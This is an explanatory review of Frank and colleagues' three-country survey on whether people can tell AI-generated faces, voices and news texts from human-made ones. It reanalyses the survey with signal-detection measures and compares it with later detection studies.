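# How well people recognise AI-generated images, voices and text: the three-country survey by Frank and colleagues (2024)

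## How the survey was run

Machine-made (or synthetic) media are images, sounds or texts produced by a generative AI model. The model, or *generator*, learns the patterns in a large collection of human-made examples and produces new ones like them. By 2022 people were already using generators to deceive. Fraudsters had imitated a chief executive's voice to take $243,000 from a British company. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, describe a 17-year-old who invented a candidate for the US Congress, gave him a generated face and got him verified on Twitter.

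Between June and September 2022, eight researchers at German institutions gave 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China images, voice recordings or news texts, and asked whether each item came from a human or a machine. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) report an average accuracy close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. Participants judged most machine-made samples to be human-made. Frank and colleagues presented the work in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a computer-security conference. The meaning of the 50% figure depends largely on which samples people saw and how the researchers turned ratings into scores.

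### What earlier studies left open

Before this survey, at least five groups had measured how people perceive machine-made media, but each had tested a single medium, and mostly on people who were easy to reach. Co-author Jonas Ricker therefore goes too far when he says, in Ruhr University Bochum's press release *New Findings from AI Research* (2024), that human perception of such media had until then been "a matter of speculation".

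Who takes part in such a study matters a lot. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020), in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, recruited 496 people through Facebook, Reddit, WhatsApp and similar channels. Of those who stated their background, 54% studied, taught or worked in AI. This group labelled 77% of the faces correctly, against 62% for everyone else, so the overall figure of 70% depends on who was recruited as much as on the faces. For voices, Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021), in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, built an online game and analysed the 472 players who stayed for at least ten rounds. More than half rated their own IT skills at four or five out of five, and 367 were not native speakers of English, the language of the recordings. IT skill made no difference, but being a native speaker helped a little. The game also showed the right answer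 after every round, so players could learn as they went.

The text studies used more ordinary participants, but all were American. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced the text generator GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested about 80 people per experiment on longer news articles. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) had 780 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, judge five passages each. Nightingale and Farid's study of faces had 315 paid respondents.

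These results were not directly comparable, because even the scoring differed. Hulzebosch and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, Brown and colleagues left such answers out, and Clark and colleagues did not offer the option. So it was hard to tell whether voices fool people more than faces do, or whether Germans recognise fakes better than Americans do. Frank and colleagues used the same procedure for three media in three countries. They chose the countries because good generators existed for all three languages, large groups of participants were available there, and the cultures differ.

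They also preregistered the study by depositing the sampling and analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive, before collecting any data. This makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing which one gives an interesting result. The plan listed three questions: whether people can identify machine-made media, which demographic factors affect their accuracy, and which cognitive factors do. In the plan, the researchers also predicted that faces would be the most convincing medium, followed by voices and then texts, and that Western and Chinese participants would differ along the lines of analytic and holistic thinking. They report one departure from the plan. They had meant to run their full statistical analysis on the raw ratings as well as on accuracy, but for lack of space they ran the regressions on accuracy alone.

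### The samples

Frank and colleagues took their face images from an existing set assembled by Nightingale and Farid, which contains 400 portraits generated by StyleGAN2 and a real counterpart for each. They used 16 of these pairs, with equal shares of each gender and ethnicity. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network, which means that two neural networks are trained in competition. One produces images and the other classifies images as real or generated, and training continues until the classifier can no longer tell real images from generated ones.

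Nightingale and Farid built that set in a way that makes the task hard. They checked by hand that the generated faces had uniform backgrounds and no obvious rendering flaws. To match each generated face with a real one, they used an image-recognition network that represents a face as 4,096 numbers, searched the 70,000 real photographs in StyleGAN2's training data for those with the closest numbers, and picked by eye the best match in posture, expression and accessories. In *Synthetic faces*, an earlier report on the same project, Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) add that they avoided real photographs with giveaways such as a complex background or other people in the scene.

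The survey used hand-picked portraits, so participants could not tell real images from fake ones by spotting a smeared ear or by assuming that a group photo must be real. This is arguably the right way to test deception, since a forger would also discard flawed images. Hulzebosch and colleagues removed badly flawed faces from their test for the same reason. But the results hold only for hand-picked portraits, not for all the images StyleGAN2 produces.

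**Voices.** The machine-generated voices came from a two-step text-to-speech pipeline. Tacotron 2 converts text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and HiFi-GAN converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. Each language had its own trained models and its own public collection of recordings. From each collection, the researchers randomly drew 15 recordings as the human samples, then drew 15 others and fed their texts to the pipeline, so nobody heard the same passage in both a human and a machine version. CISPA's *New results in AI research* (2024), a press release from one of the institutes involved, describes the clips as excerpts from literature.

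The survey used Tacotron 2, which produces fake speech that is hard to recognise. It was one of the two systems that players found difficult in a game Müller and colleagues ran with 13 methods of faking speech. Players' accuracy was about 50–60% for these two systems and more than 95% for the easiest methods.

Frank and colleagues generated the fake news articles with GPT-3, a large language model that continues the text it is given. They used the few-shot method described by Brown and colleagues, which puts a few worked examples of the desired output in the model's input. Here the input held two complete news articles, each with a title, short summary and body, followed by the title and summary of a third, for which GPT-3 generated the body. The articles came from National Public Radio in the United States, Tagesschau in Germany and China Central Television, with ten per country from each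 of three categories: business, national and international news. The researchers generated up to five fakes per article, then drew 15 real and 15 generated texts at random, balancing them by category and length.

They set the model to penalise repetition so that it would not just copy the summary, and they corrected spaces, punctuation and date formats in the output without changing the meaning. The generated texts were 90–100 words long in English and German and 130–140 characters long in Chinese. One reports a magnitude 7.3 earthquake off Fukushima, with a tsunami advisory, the number of households without power and a television network cited as the source.

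Limiting the texts to a hundred words probably didn't make the task much harder, at least for English. Brown and colleagues found the same 52% accuracy for GPT-3 articles of about 200 words and about 500 words.

### The participants and the questions

Lightspeed Research, a panel provider of the market-research company Kantar, recruited the participants. Panel providers keep a pool of people who are paid to answer surveys, and select from it by quota so that the sample resembles the country's population in traits like age. Lightspeed calculated a cost of €2.70 per completed survey but did not tell the researchers how much of that went to participants.

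Each participant judged only one medium, which the software assigned at random. The survey first asked about age, gender, education and how well the person knew deepfakes (the popular word for convincing machine-made media). Participants then rated 32 samples for faces, or 30 for voices or texts, in random order on a scale from −3 ("definitely non-human") to +3 ("definitely human"), with 0 for unsure. They knew that the set contained both real and machine-made samples but not that it contained equal numbers of each, so they could not use the split to correct themselves, for example by switching to "machine" after a long run of "human" answers. They were, however, more alert to machine-made media than somebody scrolling through a news feed usually is.

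After the ratings, participants completed questionnaires on personal traits, again in random order. These covered media literacy, holistic versus analytic thinking, generalised trust (how far a person trusts other people in general), political orientation, and cognitive reflection (the tendency to check a first intuition), which the researchers measured with a short test of trick questions. The researchers wrote the English and German versions themselves, their university's department of East Asian studies produced the Chinese one, and native speakers translated some of the questions back as a check. Most people in the voice group did not say what device they had listened on, so those who wore headphones can't be separated from those who used a phone speaker.

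All 3,002 participants, about 1,000 per country, had passed an attention check, a question that told them which answer to select. Frank and colleagues then excluded anyone whose completion time fell outside the 95% interval for their country and medium, or who had given every sample the same rating. This left 2,609 people: 822 in the United States, 875 in Germany and 912 in China. The press releases from CISPA and Ruhr University Bochum give 922 for China, but only 912 matches the total. The exclusions removed 18% of the American participants and 9% of the Chinese participants.

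The title of the paper has the word "representative" in it, and the word needs some discounting. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully meet the quotas, especially in China, because online panels have trouble reaching older people and people with little education. The groups that remained after cleaning looked like this:

| | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
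| Aged 18–34 | 21.3% | 21.2% | 41.6% |
| Aged 65 or older | 26.0% | 26.2% | 2.5% |
| High level of education | 54.3% | 31.7% | 66.7% |

The 2.5% amounts to 23 people, or about eight per medium. Frank and colleagues reply that machine-made media mostly circulate online, so an online panel still reaches the relevant people, and that their statistical model allows for age and education. The first point is reasonable but limited. The second does little for older Chinese people, because eight people per medium provide too little data. The American and German groups can reasonably be called "representative" in age, but the Chinese group is better described as young, educated internet users. Differences between China and the other two countries may therefore partly reflect age or schooling.

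### From ratings to scores

To calculate accuracy, the researchers converted ratings on a seven-point scale into right and wrong answers. They counted +1, +2 and +3 as "human". How they treated 0 is less clear, but their published averages are within half a percentage point of those obtained by counting every rating of 0 or below as "machine". Unsure answers were therefore either rare or scored as "machine". Scoring them that way would be a third policy, different from those of Hulzebosch and Brown.

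Accuracy is the share of right answers, and its *chance level*, the accuracy expected from guessing, is 50% because half the samples were machine-made. Someone who hears 30 clips and answers "human" every time gets all 15 human clips right and all 15 machine-made clips wrong. This person also scores 50%, so the score alone cannot distinguish them from someone who guesses.

Two rates distinguish a participant who answers by tossing a coin from one who always answers "human". The *hit rate* is the share of machine-made samples that a participant calls machine-made, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of human-made samples that a participant calls machine-made. Both rates are about 50% for the coin-tosser and zero for the participant who always answers "human".

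Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of *sensitivity*, d′ (read "d-prime"), and a measure of *response bias*, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z takes a percentage and gives the point below which that percentage of the standard bell curve lies. The curve has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas are based on a model in which each sample gives a person an impression of how machine-like it is. These impressions vary along one bell curve for human-made samples and another of the same width for machine-made ones, and the person answers "machine" when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Bias is how far the threshold is from the midpoint between those centres, and a positive c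 means that the person leans towards "human".

Some invented participants show how the measures come apart:

| Way of answering | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Says "human" 70% of the time, whatever the sample | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0 | 0.52 |
| Has some ability, no lean | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1 | 0 |
| Has the same ability, leans towards "human" | 31% | 7% | 62% | 1 | 1 |

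The last two people separate the samples equally well, yet a habit of answering "human" costs one of them seven points of accuracy. (For someone who never answers "machine" at all, z of zero is minus infinity, and analysts usually nudge the rates slightly away from 0% and 100% before calculating. The survey's cleaning rule removed such people only if they had also chosen the same number every time. Someone who alternated between +2 and +3 stayed in.)

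Other indices of bias can mislead on this kind of task. Nightingale and colleagues reported a d′ of −0.09 for their 315 viewers of faces and concluded that they had no response bias because another index, beta, was 0.99. But under the bell-curve model, beta equals the exponential of d′ times c, so it stays near 1 whenever sensitivity (d′) is near zero, however strongly people lean towards one answer.

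For every country and medium, Frank and colleagues report the percentage of human-made and of machine-made samples that participants rated as human. Subtracting these percentages from 100 gives the false-alarm rate and the hit rate, respectively. The paper doesn't report sensitivity (d′) or bias (c), but readers can calculate both from these rates for each group as a whole, though not for individuals.

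## What people got right and wrong, and which traits mattered

Average accuracy was within five percentage points of chance in eight of the survey's nine combinations of country and medium. The exception was German listeners, who averaged 59.15%. In all nine combinations, participants mistook more than half of the machine-made samples for human, from 54.93% among Chinese listeners to 78.64% among Germans looking at faces.

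| | Human-made samples rated human | Machine-made samples rated human | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, United States | 74.23% | 77.70% | 48.58% | 10.62 | −0.11 | 0.71 |
| Faces, Germany | 70.86% | 78.64% | 45.90% | 11.80 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Faces, China | 61.14% | 61.17% | 49.93% | 10.47 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Voices, United States | 73.67% | 72.20% | 50.57% | 10.38 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
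| Voices, Germany | 76.91% | 58.93% | 59.15% | 13.98 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Voices, China | 58.14% | 54.93% | 51.73% | 11.65 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Texts, United States | 72.70% | 70.28% | 51.50% | 9.40 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Texts, Germany | 67.52% | 59.27% | 54.48% | 10.30 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Texts, China | 67.88% | 62.75% | 52.45% | 10.22 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

Frank and colleagues report the first four columns of figures. The d′ and c values follow from the first two percentages in each row. For Americans looking at faces, the hit rate is 22.3% (100 minus 77.70) and the false-alarm rate is 25.8%. Their z values are −0.76 and −0.65, so d′ is −0.76 + 0.65 = −0.11, and c is half of 0.76 + 0.65, or about 0.71. When members of a group differ in how strongly they favour one answer, pooling their answers usually brings d′ a little closer to zero than it is for a typical member.

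People in all three countries called machine-made faces human more often than real ones, though in China the difference was only 0.03 of a percentage point. With voices and texts, they called the human-made samples human more often. The abstract's statement that participants rated machine-made media "as more likely to be human-generated" is easy to misread as a comparison with human-made media.

The percentages are also safer to use than the average ratings on the seven-point scale, because two tables in the paper's December 2023 preprint give inconsistent figures for those ratings. One table lists average ratings for human voices of 1.60 in the United States and 0.99 in Germany, a difference of 0.61, but the table of differences between countries lists it as 0.03. The figures for the other pairs of countries do not match either.

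### Different errors behind similar scores

American and Chinese viewers were about equally accurate on faces, and neither group could tell generated faces from real ones. Americans called about three quarters of all the portraits human, so they caught 22% of the generated faces and wrongly doubted 26% of the real ones. Chinese viewers were more suspicious of both kinds, catching 39% of the generated faces and wrongly doubting 39% of the real ones. The bias towards answering "human" was 0.71 for the Americans and 0.28 for the Chinese.

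Frank and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off with a statistical model. They drew 20,000 pairs of values from the model's estimates for China and Germany and counted how often each country's value was higher. China's was higher in 95% of the pairs for generated faces, while Germany's was higher in 83% for real faces.

Faces are the best medium for comparing countries, because all three groups judged the same set of portraits. The voices and texts differed between languages, so differences between countries there may come from the material rather than the participants. Even for faces, it isn't clear why Chinese participants were more likely to answer "machine". They were younger and better educated. They also averaged 1.49 right answers out of three on the test of cognitive reflection, against 1.04 in Germany and 0.49 in the United States, and people who scored high on that test answered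 "machine" more often. But the Chinese participants were also the most trusting of the three groups, and trusting people answered "machine" less often.

### The German voices

German listeners caught 41.1% of the generated voices and mistook 23.1% of the real ones for generated, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.51 and a response bias (c) of about 0.48. American listeners mistook a similar share of real voices, 26.3%, but caught only 27.8% of the generated ones. The Germans therefore scored higher because they heard a difference between real and generated voices, not because they were more suspicious, though they still missed most of the fakes.

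Frank and colleagues suspect that the German clips were worse because they sounded more "robotic" and noisier than those in the other languages, though they call this anecdotal and say that their data cannot establish the cause. They doubt that the survey's set-up was responsible, since the instructions were almost identical for all three media and a fault would have shown up in the others too. Only Germans heard the German clips, so the survey cannot show whether they did well because the clips were poor or because they were better listeners. Poor clips are still the more likely explanation, because each language had its own speech models and German participants showed no general talent for the task. Those who judged faces had the lowest accuracy of all nine groups.

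The German clips also matter for the ranking of the three media. Frank and colleagues report that voices were the least convincing, although they had expected texts to be. They suggest two reasons. A speech system has to reproduce a given text exactly, in a believable voice with the right pitch and rhythm, whereas a text generator can continue a summary in many equally good ways. GPT-3 was also far larger than the speech models and was trained on far more data.

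But this ranking uses only people's success on machine-made samples, which rises whenever people become more suspicious of everything. Frank and colleagues say that the ranking holds without the German voices. That depends on the Chinese listeners' readiness to answer "machine", since Americans caught slightly fewer generated voices than generated texts. Overall accuracy gives a different order in both countries, and it is the one the researchers had predicted. Among Americans, accuracy was 48.58% for faces, 50.57% for voices and 51.50% for texts, and among the Chinese it was 49.93%, 51.73% and 52.45%. These differences of one or two points are too small to support much, but the evidence that voices are the weakest medium comes mainly from the German clips.

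### Were people simply guessing?

The abstract describes the majority of participants as "simply guessing". An average near 50% doesn't show this, because a mix of good judges and consistently mistaken ones could produce the same average. The spread of individual scores is a better test.

Someone who guesses on 30 samples, with an even chance of being right each time, gets 15 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(30 × ½ × ½), or 2.7 samples (9.1 percentage points). For the 32 faces, the standard deviation is 8.8 points. Scores vary a little less when the guesser favours one answer. For someone who answers "human" 70% of the time, the standard deviation on 30 samples is about 8.4 points.

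Among Americans reading texts, scores had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, hardly more than luck would produce. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves real differences between readers of perhaps two to four points, so the claim about guessing fits this group well. It does not fit the German listeners, whose standard deviation was 14.0 points, which leaves real differences of about 11 points after the same subtraction. If their scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one German listener in six got at least 22 of the 30 clips right, while fewer than one person in a hundred would do so by guessing. The other seven groups had standard deviations between 10.2 and 11.8 points, which suggests modest differences in ability and a lot of luck.

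The German results for faces also count against the claim, because a group of people who are guessing should not average clearly below 50%. With about 290 people in the group, the standard error of the average is roughly 0.7 points, so the German average of 45.90% is about six standard errors below chance. Something in the portraits must have misled these viewers. However, the standard error accounts only for which people took part, not for which images were chosen, and with only 16 generated faces, a few unusual ones could shift the average by several points. Frank and colleagues also write that participants in all three countries did worse than chance on faces, but China's average of 49.93% is not meaningfully below 50%.

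When people guessed, they leaned towards "human". American readers gave that answer about 71% of the time, whether a person or a machine had written the text. The true lean may be even stronger, since "unsure" ratings apparently counted as "machine". It is not necessarily naive, because participants did not know what share of the items was fake, and someone who expects few fakes will sensibly answer "human" most of the time.

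### Trust, reflection and familiarity with deepfakes

To find out which traits mattered, Frank and colleagues ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome changes with a trait while holding other factors steady. The outcome was a participant's chance *p* of labelling a sample correctly. In its full form, the model can be written as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = country + education + age + time per sample + trait

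The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of being right. It is zero when *p* is 50% and positive when *p* is higher. The model lets the effects of age and education differ between countries, but estimates for one country inform those for the others. For texts, the researchers left out education because the model predicted new data better without it.

Frank and colleagues fitted the model separately to human-made and machine-made samples, which can reveal a change in bias. They also entered the traits one at a time, because putting correlated traits into one model can hide real relationships or create false ones, and choosing the right combination requires knowing what causes what. The effects therefore cannot be added up. If trusting people also tend to score low on the reflection test, for instance, the two coefficients partly measure the same thing.

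Three traits mattered for all three media. In the table, a positive number means that people with more of the trait were more often right about that kind of sample. The brackets show 89% intervals, which have an 89% probability of containing the true value under the model.

| Trait | Medium | Human-made samples | Machine-made samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised trust | Voices | 0.16 [0.12, 0.20] | −0.11 [−0.15, −0.07] |
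| | Faces | 0.11 [0.07, 0.14] | −0.11 [−0.14, −0.07] |
| | Texts | 0.09 [0.05, 0.12] | −0.10 [−0.13, −0.07] |
| Cognitive reflection | Voices | −0.14 [−0.24, −0.04] | 0.17 [0.07, 0.27] |
| | Faces | −0.22 [−0.31, −0.11] | 0.17 [0.08, 0.28] |
| | Texts | −0.09 [−0.19, −0.01] | 0.16 [0.07, 0.25] |
| Familiarity with deepfakes | Voices | 0.85 [0.48, 1.53] | −0.68 [−1.32, −0.36] |
| | Faces | −0.36 [−0.47, −0.27] | 0.22 [0.11, 0.32] |
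| | Texts | −0.30 [−0.38, −0.22] | 0.18 [0.10, 0.26] |

In every row the two coefficients have opposite signs. Whatever a trait adds on one kind of sample, it takes away on the other.

More trusting listeners were mainly readier to say "human", with little gain in overall accuracy. Americans were right about 73.7% of human voices, which corresponds to log odds of 1.03. One standard deviation more trust adds 0.16, bringing the log odds to 1.19 and the success rate to 76.7%. On generated voices, the same extra trust lowers the success rate from 27.8% to 25.6%. Overall accuracy therefore rises by less than half a percentage point, from 50.7% to just over 51%.

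The other traits follow the same pattern. Adding the two coefficients in a row roughly shows how much a trait changes people's ability to separate the samples. The sums are 0.05, 0.00 and −0.01 for trust, and 0.03, −0.05 and 0.07 for cognitive reflection, so these traits mainly shift response bias. Trusting people are more likely to judge a sample real, and reflective people are more likely to judge it generated, whether or not it is.

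Frank and colleagues hypothesised that people who check their first intuition would be better at recognising deepfakes, as they are with false news stories, but this advantage did not carry over to deepfakes. One experiment they cite, which used a political deepfake video, suggests why. People who scored high on this kind of reflection were better at noticing implausible content but no better at noticing technical flaws such as lips out of sync. Noticing implausible content does not help with a portrait against a plain background, because it has none.

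Frank and colleagues interpret the opposing signs as a further indication that people were mostly guessing, so that the influence of the traits "collapses". That is true of accuracy, but trust still predicted what people answered, which it could not have done if they had answered at random. Jonas Ricker and Thorsten Holz, two of the researchers, say in the press releases from Ruhr University Bochum and CISPA that only a few factors explain how well people recognise machine-made media, but on these figures trust and reflection explain almost none of it.

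**Familiarity** is the odd one out. People who said they knew deepfakes well were more suspicious of faces and texts but *less* suspicious of voices, and the effect for voices is the largest in the table. It is also the least certain, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.53 for human voices. Frank and colleagues don't explain the reversal. A large effect in the unexpected direction, in one medium out of three, needs a replication before anyone builds a theory on it. (Its size is not directly comparable with that of trust. The researchers treated familiarity and reflection as ordered steps, and in the usual version of that method the coefficient covers the whole distance from the lowest step to the highest.)

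People who said they knew about deepfakes were not much better at judging what was AI-generated. Cooke and colleagues (2024), in *As Good As A Coin Toss*, likewise found that prior knowledge of synthetic media made no significant difference to accuracy.

### Age, education, media literacy and political values

Age made a large difference only among German listeners. In the model, their accuracy falls steadily from 68.6% in the youngest group to 51.0% in the oldest. It falls much less for Germans judging faces (from 47.2% to 44.2%) and for Chinese readers (from 53.3% to 50.5%). Frank and colleagues conclude that demographic traits matter only while machine-made media still have audible or visible faults.

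That fits the data, although it rests on one group. Hearing also declines with age, which might matter especially for noisy clips, and the survey had no usable record of how people listened. The small effects elsewhere are weak evidence that age is unimportant, because a trait can hardly predict success at a task almost everyone fails. Cooke and colleagues did find lower accuracy among older people. The age estimates also combine human-made and machine-made samples, so if older people answered "human" more often but their overall accuracy stayed the same, the estimates would not show it.

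Education mattered even less. Accuracy rose slightly with schooling among German listeners, but the estimates for the different levels overlap. The estimates are least certain for people with little education, because the cleaned sample included only 27 of them in the United States and 36 in China.

The media-literacy questionnaire had four parts, and most of its clearer effects were again opposite for real and generated items. For example, people who rated their technical media skills highly did better on real faces (0.22) and worse on generated ones (−0.23). Holistic thinking had very small and inconsistent effects, none larger than 0.05. It could not have produced the predicted contrast between West and East anyway, because the German participants scored slightly higher on it than the Chinese participants (4.97 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale).

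The survey measured political orientation with an index of materialist values, which roughly means putting order and economic security ahead of self-expression. More materialist participants did worse on generated voices (−0.11) and generated texts (−0.15). The preprint is inconsistent about faces. According to its discussion section, these participants "were worse at identifying forged images", but in the regression table they did better on generated faces (0.26, interval 0.15 to 0.38) and worse on real ones (−0.41). The results section matches the table, so the sentence in the discussion is probably a mistake.

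## Newer generators and trained viewers

Generators have improved since 2022, but people have also seen many more generated images, so accuracy could have moved either way. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das, of the research group Epoch AI, reports that American adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, which turns written descriptions into pictures, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%. The 54% alone does not show whether they were guessing, since that also depends on the false-alarm rate. The 17-point drop does mean that newer images are more convincing, unless viewers have become more trusting.

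### Images from newer generators

Kim and Kim (2026) got a very different result in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits on a website. Some were photographs, and the rest came from ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which apparently uses the same data, reports 80.4% accuracy for the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.9% for the Imagen 3 portraits.

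Accuracy was also well above chance in a much larger experiment, reported in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025). In its main phase, 37,568 visitors to a public website made about 540,000 judgements of pictures of people, which were either photographs or images generated by Midjourney, Adobe Firefly or Stable Diffusion. All three are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. The table compares both experiments with the American viewers in the 2022 survey, with d′ and c calculated from the two rates as before.

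| Images | Generated images caught | Real images wrongly doubted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 faces, 2022 | 22.3% | 25.8% | −0.11 | 0.71 |
| Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, 2024 | 76% | 26% | 1.35 | −0.03 |
| ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits, 2025–26 | 84.7% | 14.3% | 2.09 | 0.02 |

The lean towards "human" is missing from both newer experiments, probably because people who seek out a quiz about AI images expect to find some. Visitors to the 2024 website at first called 63% of the images fake, but lost most of that bias after a few pictures. They also learned the right answer each time, unlike participants in the 2022 survey.

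Differences between participants probably don't account for the whole gap, though. A generator's release date is a poor guide to how convincing its faces are. Kim and Kim's participants most often said they relied on a painting-like look, the texture or a feeling, and mobile users who mentioned texture scored four points higher than otherwise similar people. StyleGAN, by contrast, specialises in faces, and the psychologist Amy Dawel still counts its faces among "some of the most convincing fakes available" in Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026). Generators available at the same time also differ a lot. In *What you see is not what you get anymore* (2025), Högemann, Betke and Thomas tested 104 adults, who identified 63.7% of generated landscapes, buildings and interiors overall, but only 29% of those from the model FLUX.1-dev.

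Microsoft's online quiz falls between these results. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report 62% accuracy over about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people. Players did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. Cooke and colleagues found the reverse in *As Good As A Coin Toss*, with 46.6% accuracy for images of faces and 54.7% for landscapes. The studies disagree about which subjects are hardest, most likely because each test used different images.

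### Selection and viewing time

Kamali and colleagues measured how much the choice of images affects accuracy. For the main phase, they had picked the 450 most realistic of more than 3,000 generated images. They then reused the prompts for 39 of these to generate at least 11 more images each, and showed visitors all 482 results. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise than 84% of the unselected ones. Selection had the largest effect on the most deceptive images, lowering accuracy by 31 percentage points for those that only 30–50% of viewers had recognised as generated, compared with four points for those that more than 80% had recognised.

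The published averages of 76% and 74% understate how well visitors did on the full set of images, because Kamali and colleagues left out 72 images that viewers had judged with more than 90% accuracy.

The 2022 survey used hand-picked faces, so its results are most relevant to a fraudster who needs one good profile picture. Someone who wants to flood a website with thousands of fake pictures can't inspect them all, and many will have visible faults.

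Viewers also need time to find those faults. Visitors to the website caught 72% of the generated images when they saw them for one second, 77% at five seconds and 82% at twenty. Accuracy on real photographs stopped improving after about five seconds. This may be because a longer look can reveal a fault in a generated image, such as a strap that melts into a jacket, but real photographs seldom contain anything that proves they are real.

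Cooke and colleagues tried to imitate scrolling through a news feed, and their 1,276 participants did much worse. Their accuracy averaged 49.4% on images and 51.2% across all media. They were right about 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those with machine-made content, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.09 and a bias (c) of 0.33. These results are close to those of the 2022 survey. Cooke and colleagues suspect that the feed-like conditions lowered accuracy. Short viewing time alone would not explain the low scores, because Kamali's participants were right 72% of the time when they saw images for one second.

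### Voices and video

People judge video slightly more accurately when it has sound. In *As Good As A Coin Toss*, participants scored 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on audio and 54.5% on video with sound. Thirty of the clips appeared both with and without sound, and accuracy on these rose from 50.7% to 55.9% when sound was included. Participants also judged speech slightly more accurately when they knew the language. On audio alone, they scored 55.3% for languages they knew and 52.3% for foreign ones.

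The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people took cloned voices, which imitate a particular person, for the real speaker in 80% of cases. This figure is not comparable with the 2022 survey's figures for generated voices, because recognising whose voice it is and deciding whether a machine produced it are separate judgements. A listener can find a clone a perfect likeness and still suspect that it is a clone. The 80% figure is therefore better evidence of the danger of impersonation than of how well people detect generated voices.

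Listeners do somewhat better in direct tests of detection. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026, three of them on voices. Listeners did better than chance in all three, and 36 native speakers of Korean were right 75.4% of the time. The three studies had only 380 listeners in total, and one found conditions under which people could not tell the voices apart at all. Still, their results are more consistent than most of the 2022 survey's own data with its suggestion that voices are the weakest medium for AI generators.

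### Text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another study in which participants mistook GPT-4o's text for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In the 2022 survey, American readers judged 70.3% of GPT-3's news articles to be human-written. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because a chat partner, unlike an article, can adapt to questions. The 77% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often participants judged human chat partners to be human.

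Accuracy in the 30 studies that Ramos reviewed ran from 28% to 100%. Both extremes come from tests of text, and both are weak evidence: the 28% is from 20 language instructors who judged Arabic translations, and the 100% from two expert poets who each recognised a machine-made poem. Most of the larger text studies lie between about 50% and 66%:

- 151 online consumers judged restaurant reviews with 53.2% accuracy.
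- 60 trainee teachers averaged 49.9% on essays written in the style of 17-year-old pupils.
- 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.53, roughly that of the German listeners in 2022.
- 576 Hungarian readers identified the author of short narratives correctly in 66% of cases.

Ramos concludes that people in general do not distinguish AI-generated from human-made content reliably better than chance. Only two of the 24 estimates for text had a confidence interval wholly above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and all three for voices. However, Ramos calculated these intervals from the number of raters in each study and ignored how many items each rater judged. For example, two people who assessed applications to a physical-therapy programme recognised AI-written personal statements with 97%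 and 99% accuracy. With only two raters, the interval around such a score extends down to about 33%, so the study counts as one in which people did not reliably beat chance.

The tally therefore understates what some readers can do. Those two assessors also agreed closely with each other, so luck is an unlikely explanation. They knew the genre well, and the AI statements may have had a recognisable pattern. But expertise in a subject is not enough. Experienced surgeons identified the authorship of full-length manuscripts in their own specialty only 54% of the time, and members of a medical school's admissions committee scored 56% on personal statements. Evaluators in several of these studies also rated the AI documents as better written, so they may have mistaken better writing for human writing.

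### Why generated faces can look more real than photographs

Something similar happens with faces, which may help explain why the German viewers in the 2022 survey did worse than chance. A viewer who is reliably right 46% of the time could score 54% by reversing every answer, so such a viewer perceives a difference but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Miller and colleagues called this *AI hyperrealism* in 2023. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) summarises their explanation, which uses a common model of how people perceive faces. In this model, each face is a point in a space whose dimensions are facial features. The average face lies at the centre, and distinctive faces lie far from it. Most real faces have fairly typical values on any one dimension, so typical features dominate the photographs a generator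 learns from, and training reinforces them. As a result, generated faces end up closer to the centre than real ones. People find them more familiar and less memorable, and take this ordinariness as a sign that the face belongs to a real person.

The effect was strongest for White faces. The 2022 survey used equal numbers of faces from each ethnic group, so its averages may understate how misleading the White faces were.

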